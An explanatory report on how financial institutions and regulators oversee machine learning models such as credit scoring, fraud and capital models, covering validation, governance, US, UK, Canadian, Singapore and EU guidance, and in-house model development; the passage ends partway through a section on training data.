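# Human oversight of machine learning models in finance: what gives institutions and regulators confidence in them

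## Financial models in use and the people who answer for them

Banks, insurers, lenders and trading firms use models to help decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent, how much money to hold against losses, and what to buy and sell. Here, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to input data to produce estimates. In a machine learning model, a computer learns the relationship between inputs and estimates from past examples, whereas in older models a person chose most of that relationship. Human oversight is the work people do to check a model before launch, monitor it afterwards, overrule it in particular cases and occasionally switch it off. Firms do this to avoid losing money on bad estimates, and because their supervisors, the public authorities that oversee them day to day, want reasons to trust results the firms produced themselves.

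This definition follows the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The definition therefore covers a program that estimates a 6% chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay as agreed), but not a rule that rejects every applicant under 18.

A model counts as deployed once its output feeds real decisions. *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027. It divides a model into inputs, processing, and a result in a form that staff can use. The result matters as much as the processing, though arguments about machine learning tend to be about the processing. The same result of 6% has a different role when an underwriter, an employee who decides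 loan applications, reads it on a screen than when software turns it straight into an approval.

### Four models and one lender

A loan-scoring model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and repayment history. The lender uses that estimate to approve or decline the loan. A fraud model scores each card payment as it happens. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or alerts an analyst.

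Capital models affect customers only indirectly. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that the owners bear losses before depositors do. Some banks have their supervisor's permission to calculate the required amount with their own credit risk models, known as internal ratings-based models. If such a model underestimates risk, the bank is left short of capital in a recession. Trading models forecast prices or value contracts that are rarely traded, and a trader or another program acts on the result.

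Mistakes show up much sooner in some of these models than in others. A forecast of today's prices can be checked by the evening. If a fraud model misses a false charge, a customer who spots it will usually complain within weeks. Mistakes in a credit model emerge over months and years as loans go bad. A capital model is only really tested in a downturn, and its builders may have left by then.

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year. Its model approves 55,000, declines 35,000 and refers the other 10,000 to underwriters. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 8%. If all loans are the same size, the profit on 92 repaid loans covers the losses on 8 defaults, so each default cancels the profit on 92 ÷ 8 = 11.5 repaid loans. An extra default also loses the profit expected on that loan, so it costs the lender the profit on 12.5 repaid loans. If the default rate among the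 55,000 approved loans rises by one percentage point, the lender has 550 more defaults and loses the profit on 6,875 repaid loans.

### Why a learned model is harder to oversee

Lenders have traditionally used a points-based scorecard to decide loan applications. It might give 35 points for a clean repayment record, 20 for five years in the same job and 10 for owning a home, and pass anyone who reaches 50. An underwriter can redo the sum on paper and tell a rejected applicant which points were missing. The points for each input don't depend on the other inputs.

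Gradient boosting was the most common type of machine learning model in UK finance in 2024, making up 32% of the uses that firms reported for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Generative AI has since overtaken it, with 56% of reported systems in the 2026 survey, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. To build a gradient boosting model for lending, the training program makes a small decision tree that sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no tests, measures the remaining errors, adds another tree to reduce them, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The final estimate is the sum of all the trees' outputs. With 500 trees of eight end points each, the model contains 4,000 separate numbers plus the tests that lead to them. The lender has the complete formula, but it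 is too large for anyone to make sense of by reading it.

The inputs also interact. A short job history may count heavily against an applicant with large debts and hardly at all against one without. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs, and many more groups of three. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats this opacity as a source of model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. According to its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), risk increases when people struggle to explain a model in non-technical terms, predict its output from its input, or repeat its results.

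A scorecard can stay unchanged for years, so the version in use is the one someone checked. But a lender may refit a learned model every month, and some models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. Canadian firms asked how anyone could satisfy an approval requirement for a model that is always changing. OSFI, their supervisor, answered in the letter that came with *Guideline E-23* that each firm should set its own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. That is reasonable, though it leaves the difficulty to whoever writes the criteria. The problem was still small in the UK in 2024, when automated decisions by self-adjusting models accounted for 2% of uses.

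The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants called tracing inputs to outputs untenable for increasingly complex AI models and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Their firms must pay for the checking, and much of their concern was about generative systems. Tracing inputs to outputs is probably still useful for a credit model with 100 named inputs.

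How much scrutiny a model deserves depends on its complexity and its materiality, meaning the size of what it affects and the purpose it serves. Under the Federal Reserve's scheme, firms can measure size, for instance by the value of a loan portfolio, but must judge purpose. Models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as more material. A simple scorecard that governs an entire mortgage business therefore deserves far more scrutiny than a complex model that sorts incoming post, whose errors might only inconvenience a few people.

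### From purpose to retirement

The lender's head of personal loans requests a model to speed up decisions and reduce defaults, and becomes the model owner, the person accountable for its development, implementation and use. Under the Canadian guideline, the owner begins by writing a purpose that states what the model covers and how staff will use its output. Without a stated purpose, nobody can judge whether a use is improper, and the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when people misapply it. For example, a model that does well on salaried borrowers can still do damage in small-business lending.

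The owner also makes sure the model is listed in the model inventory, the firm's register of its models and their owners, uses, limits and validation status. Big firms would struggle to manage without one. Lloyds, for example, said in a statement carried by FF News that it had over 800 models in operation.

Developers then collect past applications with known outcomes, choose a method, train and test the model, and document what they did. The PRA expects the documentation to be detailed enough for an independent expert to work out how the model operates and replicate its results. Developers also outline the tests that staff will run after launch. This makes sense because they know the model's weak spots best, but somebody else has to review the tests because developers are helping to decide how their own work will be judged.

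Validators, who did not build the model, assess whether it works as intended and where it fails. The PRA wants them to have no stake in whether the firm approves the model, and suggests separate reporting lines and incentives to achieve this. They examine the data, question the assumptions, run further tests where needed, and send their findings and a recommendation to those who make the decision.

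A committee, or sometimes a single senior manager, approves models for use. They can approve a flawed model, which OSFI accepts if compensating measures are in place or if the people involved justify using the model despite the known weakness. For example, a lender's committee might hear that a model performs badly on self-employed applicants and approve it on condition that all of those applicants go to underwriters.

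Engineers then move the model into the live system and check that live data match the data used in development. Underwriters and other users are responsible for using the model only for its intended purpose and keeping its known limits in mind. Owners, users and validators share the monitoring. A new data source, a breached error limit or a change to the algorithm triggers another review. OSFI notes that these stages need not happen in order. When a lender retrains a model every quarter, building, checking and using it overlap almost constantly.

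Eventually the firm retires the model. OSFI's reasons for retiring a model include repeated monitoring breaches, outdated data and excessive overrides. An override is a person's decision to depart from the model's recommendation in a particular case. Frequent overrides can mean that either the model or the underwriters are performing badly, and someone has to find out which before drawing conclusions. The firm keeps the retired model for a while as a benchmark or fallback.

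Internal auditors and the board of directors have roles that are not tied to one stage of a model's life. Auditors generally do not develop or validate models. They check that the firm's policy is adequate and that staff followed it. The board approves the policy, sets how much model risk the firm will accept, and receives regular reports. The PRA expects directors to challenge the outputs of the most material models and understand their limits, which is difficult for a part-time board when a model contains 500 decision trees. It also expects banks to name a senior manager who answers for model risk management as a whole. Naming one person is useful because responsibility is usually spread out. Most firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey reported three or more accountable people or bodies for their AI uses.

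### The three lines

Financial firms commonly describe this division of labour as three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, wrote the current version, which dropped the older name "three lines of defense" (IIA, 2020). The first line provides products and services to clients and manages the risks that come with them. The second line provides expertise and support on risk, and monitors and challenges how it is managed. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent opinion on how well the rest is working. At the lender, the head of personal loans, the developers and the underwriters would normally be first line, and the validators second.

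The IIA's three lines are roles that all operate at once. The older name, "three lines of defence", wrongly suggests successive barriers that an error must get past. A single team can hold both first-line and second-line roles, but the first line remains responsible for managing a risk however many other people are looking at it.

Validators are second-line staff and so part of management, which means they are, in the IIA's words, "never fully independent from management", whatever the organisation chart looks like. Internal audit is independent because it answers to the board, but it cannot vouch for anything it recently helped to run. At the lender, then, the people who know enough to examine the model in detail work for the same management that wants to use it, and internal auditors usually do not retest models.

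Supervisors have responded to this with a standard they call effective challenge, meaning critical review by experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Without standing, a junior validator may find a serious fault in the lender's model and report it accurately, and the launch may still go ahead because the head of personal loans outranks everyone in the room. Skill may be the scarcest of the three at present. Firms at the Bank of England roundtables named bottlenecks in AI expertise as one reason why their second-line staff were so cautious about new systems. A validator who cannot judge a model can do little except delay it or approve it without proper scrutiny.

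### Four things people call human oversight

When a firm states that humans oversee its model, it may mean any of four activities, and they catch different errors.

A committee approves a model before launch and at each major change. It reviews test results on past data, so it can catch a bad design, but it can't test the model on future applicants.

Most people picture human oversight as the review of single decisions, with a human in the loop who must approve an output or action before it takes effect. At the lender, underwriters review only the 10,000 referred applications, and nobody reads the other 90,000 files before the decision goes out. If the model wrongly declines some group of good applicants outright, even perfect underwriters would miss the error because they would never see those applications. Reviewing one file at a time is also a poor way to notice a slow change across thousands.

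Performance monitoring tracks default rates, the mix of applicants, and how often underwriters disagree with the model over time. It can reveal drift, a change after launch in the data a model receives or in how that data relates to outcomes. The lender eventually learns whether approved borrowers repay, but it has no repayment record for the 35,000 applicants it declined, so its default figures do not show wrongful refusals.

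The other activities get their force from the ability to change or stop the model, which requires authority. The PRA observes that the effectiveness of control staff depends on their stature, including their power to restrict a model's use. Stopping a model also requires another way to process applications. Switching it off would send underwriters another 90,000 applications a year. If each took half an hour, that would add 45,000 hours of work, enough for about 28 more full-time underwriters at 1,600 hours each. If a lender has neither those staff nor an old scorecard to fall back on, its managers are unlikely to stop the model. OSFI accordingly wants monitoring to include contingency plans for a model's failure.

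Another common phrase, "human on the loop", combines two of these activities. It means that a person watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. How effective this is depends on how quickly problems appear and how quickly the person can act. With loans, the system may approve thousands before the first default.

### The four claims behind confidence

A firm that tells its board or its supervisor to rely on a model is claiming that the model was sound at launch, that it still works, that competent people would notice and act if it stopped working, and that an outsider can check all this.

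The validation file contains the evidence that a model was sound at launch. It records what the developers assumed, how the model performed on data it was not trained on, which weaknesses the validators found and what the committee did about them. This evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the model is approved. A lender that approved its model during years of low unemployment knows little about how the model will rank applicants when unemployment rises.

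Staff can confirm that the model still works only from outcomes, which always arrive late. The lender has to wait months or years to see whether borrowers repay their loans. In the meantime, its staff have to rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the kind of people who apply.

The claim about competent people is the hardest to support, because it concerns how they respond to problems that may not have happened yet. A year without alarms could mean that the model is working well or that staff have stopped looking. More convincing evidence comes from dated accounts of past problems that show when the first sign appeared, who saw it, and how long it took before somebody with authority changed the model. A firm with no such history can run a drill by planting a fault in a test copy of the model and timing the response.

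Outsiders need records to check a model, although records don't prove that the model is good. If a lender's best modeller documents nothing, her model may be excellent, but the supervisor cannot tell it from a poor one. This is why supervisors care about the model inventory. For every model of more than negligible risk, OSFI wants an entry with the version, the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses, the known limitations, and the dates of the last review and the next. A supervisor can then pick one model out of hundreds, find the person who approved it and ask what has changed since.

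## What regulators ask of firms that use models

Supervisors set out most of their expectations for firms that use models in guidance, which mainly aims to keep firms solvent. A firm that departs from guidance breaks no law, although its supervisor may have other ways to respond. The European Union also has two laws that apply to credit scores, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These laws protect applicants, and authorities can fine firms that break either law.

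### The texts and the firms they cover

The American guidance came first, in April 2011, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), describes the guidance as a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had trusted complex models that underestimated how many losses would occur at the same time, and too few people had independently challenged those models.

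On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the revised guidance, SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies think the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many models, complex models or unusual activities. If the hypothetical lender were a bank with $5 billion in assets, the guidance would probably still be relevant to it, because its model decides 90% of applications without an underwriter.

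In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its principles, SS1/23, based on permission rather than size. They cover banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The PRA had proposed in 2022 to cover every bank, but narrowed the scope because it had not finished defining a category of simpler firms, according to *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to comments on the draft. An online lender that uses machine learning to grant every loan but calculates its capital with the standard formula is therefore outside SS1/23, though the PRA still expects it to manage the risks of its models as it would any other risk.

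Canada's Guideline E-23 has the widest reach among the texts about models. It applies to every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers and foreign branches, in proportion to its size and complexity. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines about AI rather than models on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports. In 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate capital.

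| Text | Firms covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | In force since 17 April 2026 |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | Firms with permission to use internal capital models | In force since 17 May 2024, amended 23 April 2026 |
| Canada, E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | All financial institutions | Apply in two stages, from 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
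| Euro area, ECB guide | Banks under direct ECB supervision that use internal models | Revised July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for credit scoring | Firms that supply or use the scoring systems | Start postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | In force since May 2018 |

### What counts as a model

The definition of a model matters because a firm applies its model controls only to what it classes as models. Orrick notes that SR 26-2 narrowed the American definition by requiring a method to be "complex" and excluding methods that apply only mathematical theories. The definition also excludes fixed-rule software, however much money depends on it. Orrick suggests that banks review their inventories for tools they can now remove.

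The UK definition is wider than the one in SR 11-7. The PRA includes methods whose output is qualitative, such as a ranking of products to offer a customer. When several firms asked why, it answered that it wanted recommendation systems and similar machine learning tools to be in scope. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying model controls to complex fixed-rule systems that materially affect business decisions. Its examples are electronic trading systems and systems that look for money laundering.

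OSFI went further still by including methods that rest on judgement alone. A points table that experienced underwriters agreed on without any data would be a model in Canada, but it would struggle to meet the American definition. Firms told OSFI that its definition was too broad, but it left the wording "intentionally broad". It reduces the burden by letting a firm rate a model's risk as negligible and exempt it from most of the requirements, as long as somebody approves and tracks the exemption. Trivial tools therefore get light treatment in both countries, but a Canadian firm has to assess a tool before exempting it, while an American firm can decide at the outset that the tool is not a model and keep no record of it.

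### How much a model matters

Supervisors differ in how they judge a model's importance. Under SR 26-2, a bank first considers inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, assumptions and data. It then considers materiality, which consists of exposure and purpose. If a model is immaterial, the bank may need to do little more than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. A model that predicts which customers will open a marketing email might remain immaterial for years, but it would become material if the marketing team began using its scores to decide who gets a credit offer.

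The Federal Reserve and its partners define model risk by its adverse financial consequences. A fraud model that wrongly blocks 2,000 pensioners' cards in a week could therefore easily rank below a model of bond prices, because the bank may lose only some staff time and a few accounts. OSFI rates models partly by customer impact and level of autonomy. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed in draft guidelines to judge materiality by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance is a useful addition because a fraud score can block a payment directly or go to an analyst first.

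Under the final Singapore guidelines, firms need only basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential client information, for uses like proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter controls.

### What validation must cover

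SR 26-2 keeps the three components of validation from the 2011 guidance. Validators assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the model's purpose. They carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. They also monitor the model as products, clients and markets change.

Conceptual soundness is hard to assess for machine learning models. A validator can ask an economist whether a scorecard's 35 points for a clean repayment record are sensible, but no theory explains why a gradient boosting model has its particular 500 trees. The agencies now accept that for some models a validator may do better with interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affected a result, or with a comparison against other models. This concession is realistic, but it makes validators rely more on outcomes analysis,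 which is slow in lending.

According to Orrick, the agencies dropped much of the detail in their older guidance, including detailed discussions of early-warning measures, analysis of overrides, and checks that the computer code does what the design specifies. The PRA kept the code checks, which it calls process verification, as one of its three validation activities. These checks can catch errors that a validator would miss by reading only the design documents. For example, a lender could build an excellent model on annual income and then connect it to a live data feed that supplies monthly income, so that every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of their actual income.

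The PRA worries that in models that recalibrate themselves, many small changes, none of them worth a review, could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the lender reviews its model whenever a recalibration raises the expected default rate among approved loans by half a percentage point. If each monthly recalibration raises it by 0.1 points, the review never happens, and after a year the rate is 1.2 points higher. On 55,000 approved loans that is 660 extra defaults, enough to cancel the profit on 8,250 repaid loans. The lender can catch this by comparing each version with the last validated one as well as with last month's. Firms complained that retesting after every recalibration would take too much computing power, especially for trading models. The PRA responded by merging its separate expectation for models that recalibrate themselves into its general one on model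 changes, so firms are still responsible for managing the risk.

A bank normally validates a model before using it. Under SR 26-2, a bank may make exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but should then tell the people concerned about the model's limits and consider capping its use or watching it more closely. In a sudden recession, for example, a lender might prefer an unvalidated new model to a validated one it knows is wrong. In the UK, the PRA also recognises that control staff may grant temporary exceptions to validation. The danger in both places is that these exceptions have no fixed time limit.

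Firms now mostly decide for themselves how often to revalidate their models. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks, the smaller local ones, to validate models every year. OSFI asks for scheduled reviews at intervals that depend on the model's risk rating, as well as reviews after a breach or a change. Its reviewers may also challenge the rating. This is sensible, because a model owner who wants less scrutiny has a reason to rate the model low.

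The ECB's guide is stricter about machine learning, though only for capital models. The ECB accepts machine learning if the bank can adequately explain the model and the model's performance justifies its complexity. A bank will have difficulty meeting these conditions if its gradient boosting model ranks borrowers only slightly better than its old scorecard, or if its own staff cannot explain why the model treats two similar borrowers differently. The guide is based on binding EU law on bank capital, which requires banks to complement statistical models with human judgement and oversight.

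### What people must do

SR 11-7 based effective challenge on validators' incentives, competence and influence. The new version, SR 26-2, replaces incentives with independence and leaves the other two much the same. The larger difference is in how a bank shows that its validators are independent. SR 11-7 covered separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. According to SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure.

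There is a good argument for judging validation by its rigour rather than by the validator's reporting line. Few people can properly examine a machine learning model, and in a small bank the best reviewer may work alongside the developer. A separate department of validators who don't understand the model adds little. But outsiders can check a reporting line quickly, whereas to judge rigour they must read the validation work, and examiners don't always have the skill or time for that. Independence also matters most when the validator's findings are unwelcome, and a close colleague of the developer may find it harder to insist on them. The agencies still mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups as something for banks to manage.

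UK regulators are firmer about the principle that validation should be independent, but fairly flexible about how firms achieve it. A firm can have an independent party review the validators' test results instead of separating reporting lines.

SS1/23 has five principles. Under the first, firms identify their models and sort them into tiers by risk. The second covers governance, the third development, and the fourth independent validation. Under the fifth, firms need procedures for models that perform badly, including an independent review of post-model adjustments. A post-model adjustment is a correction to a model's output, usually by expert judgement, to offset a known weakness. For example, a lender might add two percentage points to every estimate of default risk for self-employed applicants because it knows that the model is too generous to them. Some firms worried that the PRA would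 discourage such corrections, but it agreed that they were an important tool. They still need monitoring, because an adjustment that stays in place for three years suggests that the firm has neglected to fix the model.

Firms generally welcomed a stronger role for boards, but some called the PRA's expectations of directors unrealistic. The PRA replied that a board may delegate the work to committees and senior managers, but remains ultimately responsible and needs a general understanding of model risk. It expects to see evidence that the board's oversight is effective. Firms also thought the accountable senior manager would most likely be the chief risk officer. This manager can delegate duties but remains accountable, and a firm may appoint more than one. The American agencies, by contrast, have removed their detailed list of duties for boards and senior managers.

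In Canada, senior management has to find staff with the right skills and report model risk to the board. OSFI, the federal financial regulator, wants the team to include people from several disciplines, with legal or ethics professionals where appropriate, and expects institutions to be able to prove that they have enough resources. A lawyer may notice a discrimination problem with a postcode input that the modellers had considered only as a good predictor.

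The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) holds the board and senior management responsible for AI risk, but a firm need not create a special AI committee if its existing structures are adequate. Each firm's inventory has to show who is accountable for each system. The rules on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the rules on life cycle controls and staff capability follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management*. A Singapore bank therefore has to know what AI it uses, and who is accountable for it, a year before it has to meet the detailed rules on testing and monitoring.

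### Models from outside suppliers

Many firms buy models instead of building them, and the supplier may keep the code, data and method secret. None of the supervisors accepts this as a reason to skip validation. Under SR 26-2 the bank, or an outside party it hires, should still understand the model's design and performance and compare its estimates with outcomes. The PRA accepts that suppliers will not document a model as fully as an in-house team would, but asks for enough detail to validate the firm's own use of it. OSFI wants firms to rate the risk of externally developed models on a standalone basis. If a firm cannot bring a supplier's AI within its risk limits, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the AI. Replacement can be difficult, particularly if the supplier also runs the lender's application system.

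In the United States, the three banking agencies and the supervisor of credit unions have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, with comments due by 16 November 2026 (The Paypers, 2026). The agencies think that banks applied the 2023 text too uniformly, treated its examples as requirements, and avoided new suppliers because it implied that they were riskier. The proposal covers risk assessment, oversight, acceptance of remaining risk, and governance. A bank could accept some remaining risk when reducing it is impractical or when there are few alternatives, which could easily be the case for a secret credit model from one of a handful of suppliers. If the proposal becomes final, failing to follow it would not in itself lead to supervisory action.

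### What follows from non-compliance

In SR 26-2, the agencies likewise state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance with it will not result in supervisory criticism. The summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" after "non-compliance". That qualification fits the footnote to the guidance, in which the agencies keep the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

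The effect of that footnote now depends on a second rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026 for banks under the OCC and FDIC. It defines an unsafe or unsound practice as one that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, is likely to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. It also sets a higher threshold for a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding that examiners use to make a bank fix a weakness. For lesser faults they can issue an observation, which the bank need not act on or show to its board, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026), a law firm analysis on Mondaq, adds that the harm must be to capital, asset quality, earnings,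 liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. That list does not include management quality, which examiners also rate.

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank launched a loan-scoring model without validating it. If personal loans are nearly the whole business, the examiner can probably show that the fault could do material financial harm. If they are 2% of the bank's assets, the examiner will probably issue only an observation, even though the fault affects the same number of applicants. Wrongful refusals do little financial harm to either bank, so the examiner would need to find that they also broke a law.

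Supporters of the change see it as a correction. Examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and many people found it too prescriptive yet unclear in key places. Supervisory expectations of model risk management had "ballooned" over a decade to cover many new models and processes, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Take Steps To Refocus Supervision*. A community bank with a dozen simple models could end up copying the paperwork of a bank with a thousand. Guidance also gets less scrutiny than a formal rule before it takes effect, so it is wrong to enforce it like one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of congressional review.

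The opposing argument in American Banker is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its systems, but the bank no longer knows what answer will satisfy them. Reporting from June 2026 supports the claim that examiners are still asking. Sources told Reuters that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, and had asked about human oversight and "kill switches" (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by CNA). The sources also said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management.

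The complaint is strongest for generative AI, which SR 26-2 does not cover and for which the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). For credit models, banks can still work from the definition of effective challenge and the three components of validation. Enforcement is the harder problem, because an examiner who calls a practice unsafe has to show a departure from generally accepted standards, and the agencies have just announced that their most detailed text on models is not such a standard. Perhaps industry practice will supply the standard, since most large banks built their departments around SR 11-7 and are unlikely to dismantle them at once. Industry practice becomes a weaker basis for a standard as the years pass and budgets shrink.

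Some of the opposition is political and concerns more than models. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent a letter urging the three agencies to withdraw policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Her concern in the letter was cyberattacks.

The UK made a much smaller change in the same month. Since 23 April 2026, SS1/23 has stated that its expectations are not conditions for permission to use internal capital models. A bank that receives its first permission has 12 months to meet them. It can therefore get permission before its wider model controls are finished, though the capital model itself has to pass its own tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *LIAF01/26* (2026), the notice of the amendment, presents this as a clarification of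 existing policy. SS1/23 is guidance too, but the PRA can raise shortcomings with a named senior manager in ordinary supervision.

Canada's guideline sets no penalty of its own, but OSFI ties model risk to the risk categories it uses to supervise each institution, so weak controls can count against a firm. MAS attaches no fines to its guidelines either, though how well a firm follows them can affect its assessment of the firm. The ECB can act more directly because a bank needs its permission to use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements. Losing that permission, or having conditions attached to it, can be expensive.

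### European law on credit scores

The AI Act regulates systems according to the harm they could do to people, and it classes some uses as high-risk. Of the four kinds of model described earlier (loan scoring, fraud, capital and trading), only loan scoring of individuals is high-risk. Pricing and risk assessment for individuals' life and health insurance are also high-risk. The Act expressly exempts fraud detection.

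Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a system, usually the firm that built it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is behaving abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation.

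Article 26 applies to the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial services law. A lender that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties.

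These articles require firms to give overseers the means to intervene, but they don't require a person to approve each loan. The hypothetical lender could go on deciding 90,000 applications automatically, but its overseer would need the power to stop the model. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's legislators agreed to postpone the Act's duties for credit scoring by sixteen months.

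Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human look at the case, put forward their own view and contest the result.

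Companies that sell credit scores could once argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not concern them, because they only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret.

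The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank usually does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would not have to explain it to the person under the rules on automated decisions.

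The judgment concerned a score that one company passes to another, but its reasoning also matters within a single firm. If the lender's underwriters depart from the model in 15% of referred applications after reading the file, the lender has a good argument that people are making the decisions. If they depart from it in 0.5% of cases and spend a minute on each file, a court may well conclude that the decisions are automated and the underwriters only confirm them. The lender would then need to fit one of the three exceptions for those applications as well, and a claimant's lawyer would ask early on to see its override records.

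## How an institution builds a model in-house

While building a model, developers make many of the choices that a validator, a supervisor or a court may later examine. Suppose the hypothetical lender wants to replace its points-based scorecard, which also declines about 35,000 applicants a year, with a gradient boosting model. Few of its developers' choices have one right answer, and the Federal Reserve therefore treats developers' judgement as a factor in a model's risk.

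### Purpose and the definition of default

Developers start from the owner's statement of purpose and use it to choose data, methods and tests. A lender's purpose might be to estimate the chance that an applicant for a one-year personal loan will default within 12 months, so that it can approve, decline or refer the application. Developers can then leave small-business loans out of the data. They should also talk to the underwriters, who may know that many applicants with short job histories are contractors with steady incomes.

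Next, developers need a rule that sorts past loans into good and bad. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US research group FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) counted a new account as a default if, within 12 months, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt or moved to seize the collateral. The digital bank Nubank instead checked whether customers were 65 days late six months after the date of the score (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, *Your Spending Needs Attention*, 2025).

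A short window lets developers use recent loans, but it misses borrowers who get into trouble later. A 12-month window catches most defaults on the lender's one-year loans, but on a five-year loan it would miss a borrower who defaults after losing a job in the third year. Developers record the rule they chose, the alternatives they considered and how many past loans each alternative would classify differently.

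Banks have less freedom to define default in capital models. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at the Danish bank Nykredit, uses the European Banking Authority's definition. That definition covers borrowers who are 90 days late on a material debt and those who show earlier signs of trouble, such as a restructuring that costs the bank at least 1% of the loan's value. A bank that uses one definition for approvals and another for capital will have two default rates for the same loans, so its records need to show which definition each rate uses.

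### Choosing the data

The lender should train the model only on information it had when it made each decision. This is hard because firms update their records. At Nubank, automated checks against old snapshots showed that when customers prepaid buy-now-pay-later purchases, the dates of earlier transactions changed, which leaked future information into the training data. Similarly, the lender's staff might correct an applicant's income after a missed payment. A model trained on the corrected figure would do better in tests than on new applicants, whose incomes nobody has corrected yet.

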